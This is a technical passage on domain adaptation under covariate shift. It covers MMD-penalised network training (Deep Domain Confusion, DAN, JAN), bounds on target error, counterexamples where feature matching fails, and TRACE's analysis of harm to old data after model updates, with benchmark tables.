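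*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) addresses the instability of full weighting in finite samples. Analysts have long reduced this instability by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, and the paper averages over different degrees of correction instead of choosing one. For a shift of two standard deviations, taking the square root of the weights raises the effective sample size from 18 to about 370 out of 1,000 points, but corrects only half of the shift.

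The density ratio can also overstate the difficulty of learning. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) considers a target that lies on a thin surface inside the region covered by the source. The source gives this surface zero probability, so no density ratio exists for importance weighting to estimate. A smooth function can still be learned there from source points close to the surface. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) accordingly describes the difficulty by a "transfer function" instead of a bound on the ratio. It also considers the case where some labelled target data are available. Except in a special regime, combining the source and target samples gives essentially the same rate as using only the one that does better alone.

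## Training networks to reduce MMD between source and target features

Kernel mean matching lowers the MMD by changing the weights of the source points. A neural network computes its own features, so training can lower the MMD by changing the features instead. If source and target images have nearly the same distribution of features, a classifier trained on the labelled source images might also work on the target images. In 2014 and 2015, two methods based on this idea improved accuracy on a small benchmark. Later work showed that even when the MMD between the source and target features is zero, a classifier can be perfect on the source and wrong on every target input.

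### The training objective

Each training step works as follows.

1. Pass a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images through the same network.
2. Compute the classification loss on the source images.
3. Compute MMD² between the two batches' features at one or more layers.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce

classification loss + α · Σ MMD²(source features, target features),

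where the sum runs over the chosen layers and α sets the strength of the penalty. Kernel values change smoothly as the features move, so ordinary gradient methods can minimise this sum. With a Gaussian kernel, the penalty pulls each source point towards nearby target points and pushes it away from other source points. Points many bandwidths apart barely affect each other, so the penalty has almost no effect if the bandwidth is too small.

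Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, used the linear kernel xᵀy, for which MMD is the distance between the average source and target feature vectors. They added a layer of 256 features to AlexNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and applied the penalty there. They also used MMD to choose the layer's position and width. In one test case, the position with the lowest MMD also gave the best target accuracy. The width with the lowest MMD was reasonable but not the best. They set the penalty weight α to 0.25 and warned that a much larger value squeezes all the points together.

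With a linear kernel, training can also shrink the penalty without bringing the distributions closer. If training divides every feature by ten and multiplies the next layer's weights by ten, the predictions stay the same but the MMD falls to a tenth. The guarantee on target error doesn't improve, because the RKHS norm of any loss that is linear in the features grows tenfold. In their survey *Transferability in Deep Learning*, Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022) warn that minimising MMD can change the scale of the features, which is a particular problem for regression.

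*Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) replaced the linear kernel with a weighted mix of 33 Gaussian kernels, whose bandwidths ranged from 1/16 to 16 times the median heuristic value. Its Deep Adaptation Network (DAN) applies the MMD penalty at the last three layers of AlexNet, where features depend most on the original task. Training alternates between adjusting the network to lower the MMD and adjusting the kernel weights to raise the ratio of MMD² to its estimated variance. The second step resembles learning a kernel for a powerful two-sample test, and repeating it adapts the kernel to the differences that remain.

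### The bound behind the method

Long and colleagues justify DAN with the inequality

target error ≤ source error + 2 · MMD + C,

where C covers the complexity of the predictors and the error of the best single predictor on both distributions. Training lowers the first two terms on the right. However, one step of the proof bounds a distance between the distributions by 2(1 + MMD) plus a sampling term, so C is always at least 2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the inequality holds for every network, however badly it performs on the target.

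The MMD bound from the survey by Redko and colleagues, given earlier, avoids this problem, but it applies to fixed features. Training changes the features, which also changes the joint error λ, the lowest total error on source and target that the features allow. Training can therefore lower the MMD while raising λ by more, and the increase in λ would go unnoticed without target labels.

### Gains on Office-31 and on later benchmarks

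Office-31 consists of 4,652 images of 31 kinds of office object, collected from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Long and colleagues compared three methods, all starting from the same pretrained network. The table gives the percentage of target images that each method classified correctly.

| Source → target | Fine-tuning on source | Deep Domain Confusion | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
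| Amazon → webcam | 61.6 | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| Amazon → SLR | 63.8 | 64.4 | 67.0 |
| SLR → Amazon | 51.1 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Webcam → Amazon | 49.8 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| SLR → webcam | 95.4 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Webcam → SLR | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Average | 70.1 | 70.6 | 72.9 |

Tzeng and colleagues reported a gain of seven points on the Amazon-to-webcam task, but over earlier deep features that had not been fine-tuned. Compared with a fine-tuned network, their method gained half a point on average and DAN gained 2.8 points. Versions of DAN that reduced MMD at only one layer, or with only one kernel, gained 1.0 to 1.4 points.

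Source and target features were still distinguishable after training with DAN. In two transfer tasks, a classifier trained to separate source from target did better on DAN's features than on the raw inputs. Training a network to recognise objects had made the two domains easier to tell apart, and the MMD penalty only partly reversed this.

Jiang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DAN, later used a single code library to compare such methods on larger datasets. One test uses DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches of the same 345 kinds of object. The other two use ImageNet photographs as the source and either artistic renditions or sketches as the target.

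| Method | DomainNet, average of 12 transfers | ImageNet → renditions | ImageNet → sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.3 | 35.6 | 54.9 |
| DAN | 48.4 | 39.8 | 55.7 |
| Joint MMD (JAN) | 50.0 | 41.7 | 55.7 |
| Adversarial (DANN) | 47.2 | 52.7 | 56.5 |
| Margin disparity (MDD) | 51.8 | 56.2 | 62.4 |

DANN trains a second network to separate source features from target features, and trains the main network to produce features that the second one cannot separate. MDD trains a second classifier to agree with the first on the source and disagree on the target, which is closer to the Ben-David distance. DAN beat DANN on DomainNet but did much worse on the renditions. The survey's explanation is that MMD works well with little data but is less expressive than a trained network. Small batches may also contribute, because two random batches from hundreds of classes contain mostly different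 classes, which adds noise to the MMD between them.

Better pretraining helped more than any of these methods. On the sketches, the same architecture was 29.4% accurate after standard pretraining on ImageNet and 54.9% accurate after pretraining on a much larger, loosely labelled collection. Adding DAN to the better-pretrained network raised its accuracy by 0.8 points.

### Identical features with opposite labels

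A network that gives every image the same features has an MMD of zero but is useless. The classification loss prevents this outcome because such a network also fails on the source. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a network classifies the source correctly and matches the source and target feature distributions, but still fails on the target.

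The source is uniform on (−1, 0), with label 0 up to −1/2 and label 1 above it. The target is uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 from there on. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct on both domains, so λ is 0. If the network computes one feature, x + 1 for source points and x − 1 for target points, both sets of features are uniform on (0, 1). Every distance between the two feature distributions is then zero, including the MMD with any kernel.

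In the source, features above 1/2 have label 1. In the target, features above 1/2 have label 0. At each feature value, any classifier is therefore right in one distribution and wrong in the other, so

source error + target error = 1

for every classifier that uses this feature. Training that brings the source error to zero makes the target error 100%. The map has raised λ from 0 to 1. It has also turned a covariate shift in the inputs into a concept shift in the features, because the same feature value now has different labels in the two distributions.

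If the network computes 2 − x instead of x − 1 for target points, the features are again uniform on (0, 1), but now the labels agree.

| Input | Distribution | True label | Feature, failing map | Feature, working map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | source | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | source | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | target | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.75 | target | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both maps reduce the source error and the MMD to zero, so the training objective doesn't favour the one that works. Choosing between them requires target labels or an assumption about how inputs relate to labels.

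### When the classes have different proportions

Matching the features exactly also forces errors whenever a class is more common in one distribution than in the other. Suppose 10% of the source patients and 30% of the target patients have pneumonia. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, any classifier flags the same share of patients in each. A classifier that flags 10% can be perfect on the source, but must miss at least two thirds of the target's pneumonia cases, an error rate of at least 20%. Flagging more patients can lower the target error, but the two error rates always add up to at least 20%, the difference between the proportions of patients with pneumonia.

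Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers features that match only partly. For two classes,

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(features))²,

provided that the first distance is at least as large as the second. Each d is a Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure between 0 and 1 based on the KL divergence of each distribution from their average. Here d(labels) compares the class proportions, and d(features) compares the feature distributions. For the pneumonia example with identical features, the bound gives only 2.3%, far less than the 20% from direct counting. In the example on the interval (0, 1) it gives zero, because the classes are equally common, although the errors add up to 100%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

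Under the bound, a low MMD does not always force errors. With a linear kernel, the MMD is zero whenever the average features agree, and the distributions may still differ enough for a classifier to flag 10% of patients in one and 30% in the other. Matching the distributions only partly can therefore be better than matching them exactly.

Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on three digit-image datasets with different class proportions, using DANN instead of an MMD penalty. In four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The bound predicts this pattern, although overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve.

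### Information that the features discard

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, trace such failures to features that discard information. In one of their examples, each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target.

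A network that keeps only one coordinate has zero MMD between its source and target features, whichever coordinate it keeps, because each coordinate alone is uniform in both distributions. Either coordinate also lets it classify the source perfectly, since a negative first coordinate there always comes with a positive second one. On the target, the network is always right if it kept the second coordinate and always wrong if it kept the first.

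Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting a predictor to a fixed set of features can only lower the Ben-David distance and raise λ. They propose a bound on target error with three terms:

- the source error, reweighted towards the target where the source has enough data
- a penalty for target points in regions where the source has little data
- the extra target error caused by information that the features discard

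Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate the first two terms, but not the third. The third is zero if the input can be recovered exactly from the features, but such features cannot make source and target overlap more than they already do. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest also training the network to reconstruct its inputs, so that it discards less information.

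Their bound does not require the two distributions to match. A target made up of only some of the source's classes differs from the source, but a classifier trained on the source already covers it. They also use two pairs of distributions to show that MMD can be a poor guide here. The source covers the whole target in the first pair and only part of it in the second, yet the second pair has the smaller MMD.

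Johansson and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and found that DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed digits from the target, even though ordinary training on the source needed no adaptation. If three of ten equally common digits are missing from the target and the features match exactly, the source and target errors must add up to at least 30%, by the same counting as in the pneumonia example. When they kept DANN's features but refitted the classifier on target labels, it did almost as well as a network trained fully on the target. In this experiment the features had kept the information about the labels, so the errors came from matching the wrong classes with each other.

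### Matching labels as well as features

One way to address these results is to match the joint distribution of features and labels. Target labels are missing, so the Joint Adaptation Network (JAN) of 2017 uses the network's predictions in their place. Its kernel multiplies a similarity between features by a similarity between predicted class probabilities, so two images count as similar only if both their features and their predicted classes are similar. JAN did slightly better than DAN on two of the three larger benchmarks above, and the same on the third.

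A joint MMD computed from features and predictions cannot detect the failure in Zhao and colleagues' example. Each prediction depends only on the features, so if the features have the same distribution in source and target, pairs of features and predictions do too, and the joint MMD is zero. With true target labels it would be positive, because a feature of 0.25 goes with label 0 in the source and label 1 in the target.

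Another approach is to match each class separately. The Contrastive Adaptation Network of Jiang and colleagues estimates target labels by clustering, then compares source and target features class by class, using batches that contain the same classes from both domains. With correct labels, this solves the problem of unequal class proportions, because pneumonia patients are compared only with pneumonia patients. But in the example with opposite labels, clustering would give every target point the label of the source points it overlaps. Every estimated label would be wrong, and the MMD within each class would again be zero.

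Both replies therefore work only if most of the estimated target labels are right from the start, which is plausible when a classifier trained on the source already does fairly well on the target. A few real target labels provide a more reliable start. Under a protocol with fewer source images, adding three labelled target images per class (93 in total) raised DAN's Amazon-to-webcam accuracy from 66.0% to 85.7%. That gain of almost 20 points is nearly three times the gain from DAN's penalty in the table above.

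### Choosing training data by MMD

An engineer can also lower the MMD by choosing which new data to train on. Anjidani and colleagues study what happens to the old data when a model trained on shifted data replaces the original one. For example, a hospital might update a classifier for new scanners and want it to keep working on images from the old ones. TRACE bounds the resulting change in error on the source, whereas the other bounds in this section concern the target. Its bound adds up four parts:

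- the gap between training error and true error for the old model
- the same gap for the new model
- the difference between the two models' outputs on the target data
- a penalty for the shift in the inputs

The penalty can use either the Wasserstein distance or the MMD multiplied by the RKHS norm of the loss. The researchers estimate this norm by fitting a kernel regression to observed losses. They describe the estimate as a way to set the scale of the MMD, not as a certified upper bound.

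In their DomainNet experiment, a model trained on photographs learned to classify paintings. In each of five rounds, they added 50 labelled paintings and fine-tuned the model. One strategy chose the paintings with the lowest MMD from the photographs, and the other chose those with the lowest Wasserstein distance. Both strategies computed distances on features from a fixed network. Harm is the change in error on the original photographs, in percentage points.

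| Labelled paintings | MMD strategy: MMD | Output change | Harm | Wasserstein strategy: distance | Output change | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.177 | 27.8 | 3.35 | 0.0182 | 42.2 | 5.82 |
| 100 | 0.129 | 39.1 | 3.69 | 0.0051 | 48.9 | 8.71 |
| 150 | 0.106 | 55.0 | 2.21 | 0.0043 | 47.0 | 6.76 |
| 200 | 0.099 | 53.5 | 4.40 | 0.0036 | 45.4 | 5.71 |
| 250 | 0.098 | 66.6 | 4.48 | 0.0034 | 44.7 | 5.11 |

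Under the MMD strategy, MMD fell from 0.177 to 0.098 while harm rose from 3.35 to 4.48 points. Error and MMD had also moved in opposite directions at the relays in the power grid. A low MMD limits how differently one fixed model performs on photographs and paintings, but it does not limit how much two models differ, and the difference between the old and new models' outputs more than doubled.

In Anjidani and colleagues' figures, harm under the Wasserstein strategy rose from 5.82 to 8.71 points and then fell to 5.11, although they say it fell steadily. It was higher than under the MMD strategy in every round, although they present the Wasserstein strategy as the more reliable one. The figures have no error bars, so the differences between neighbouring rounds may be noise. Still, the MMD strategy had the larger increase in output change and did less harm, contrary to the paper's explanation.

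In a second experiment, the researchers scored 20 candidate updates to a model trained on photographs, each fine-tuned on sketches. The score was the change in outputs plus the shift penalty, and its rank correlation with the actual harm was 0.94. However, the MMD and the Wasserstein distance were almost the same for all 20 candidates, so the ranking came almost entirely from the change in outputs.
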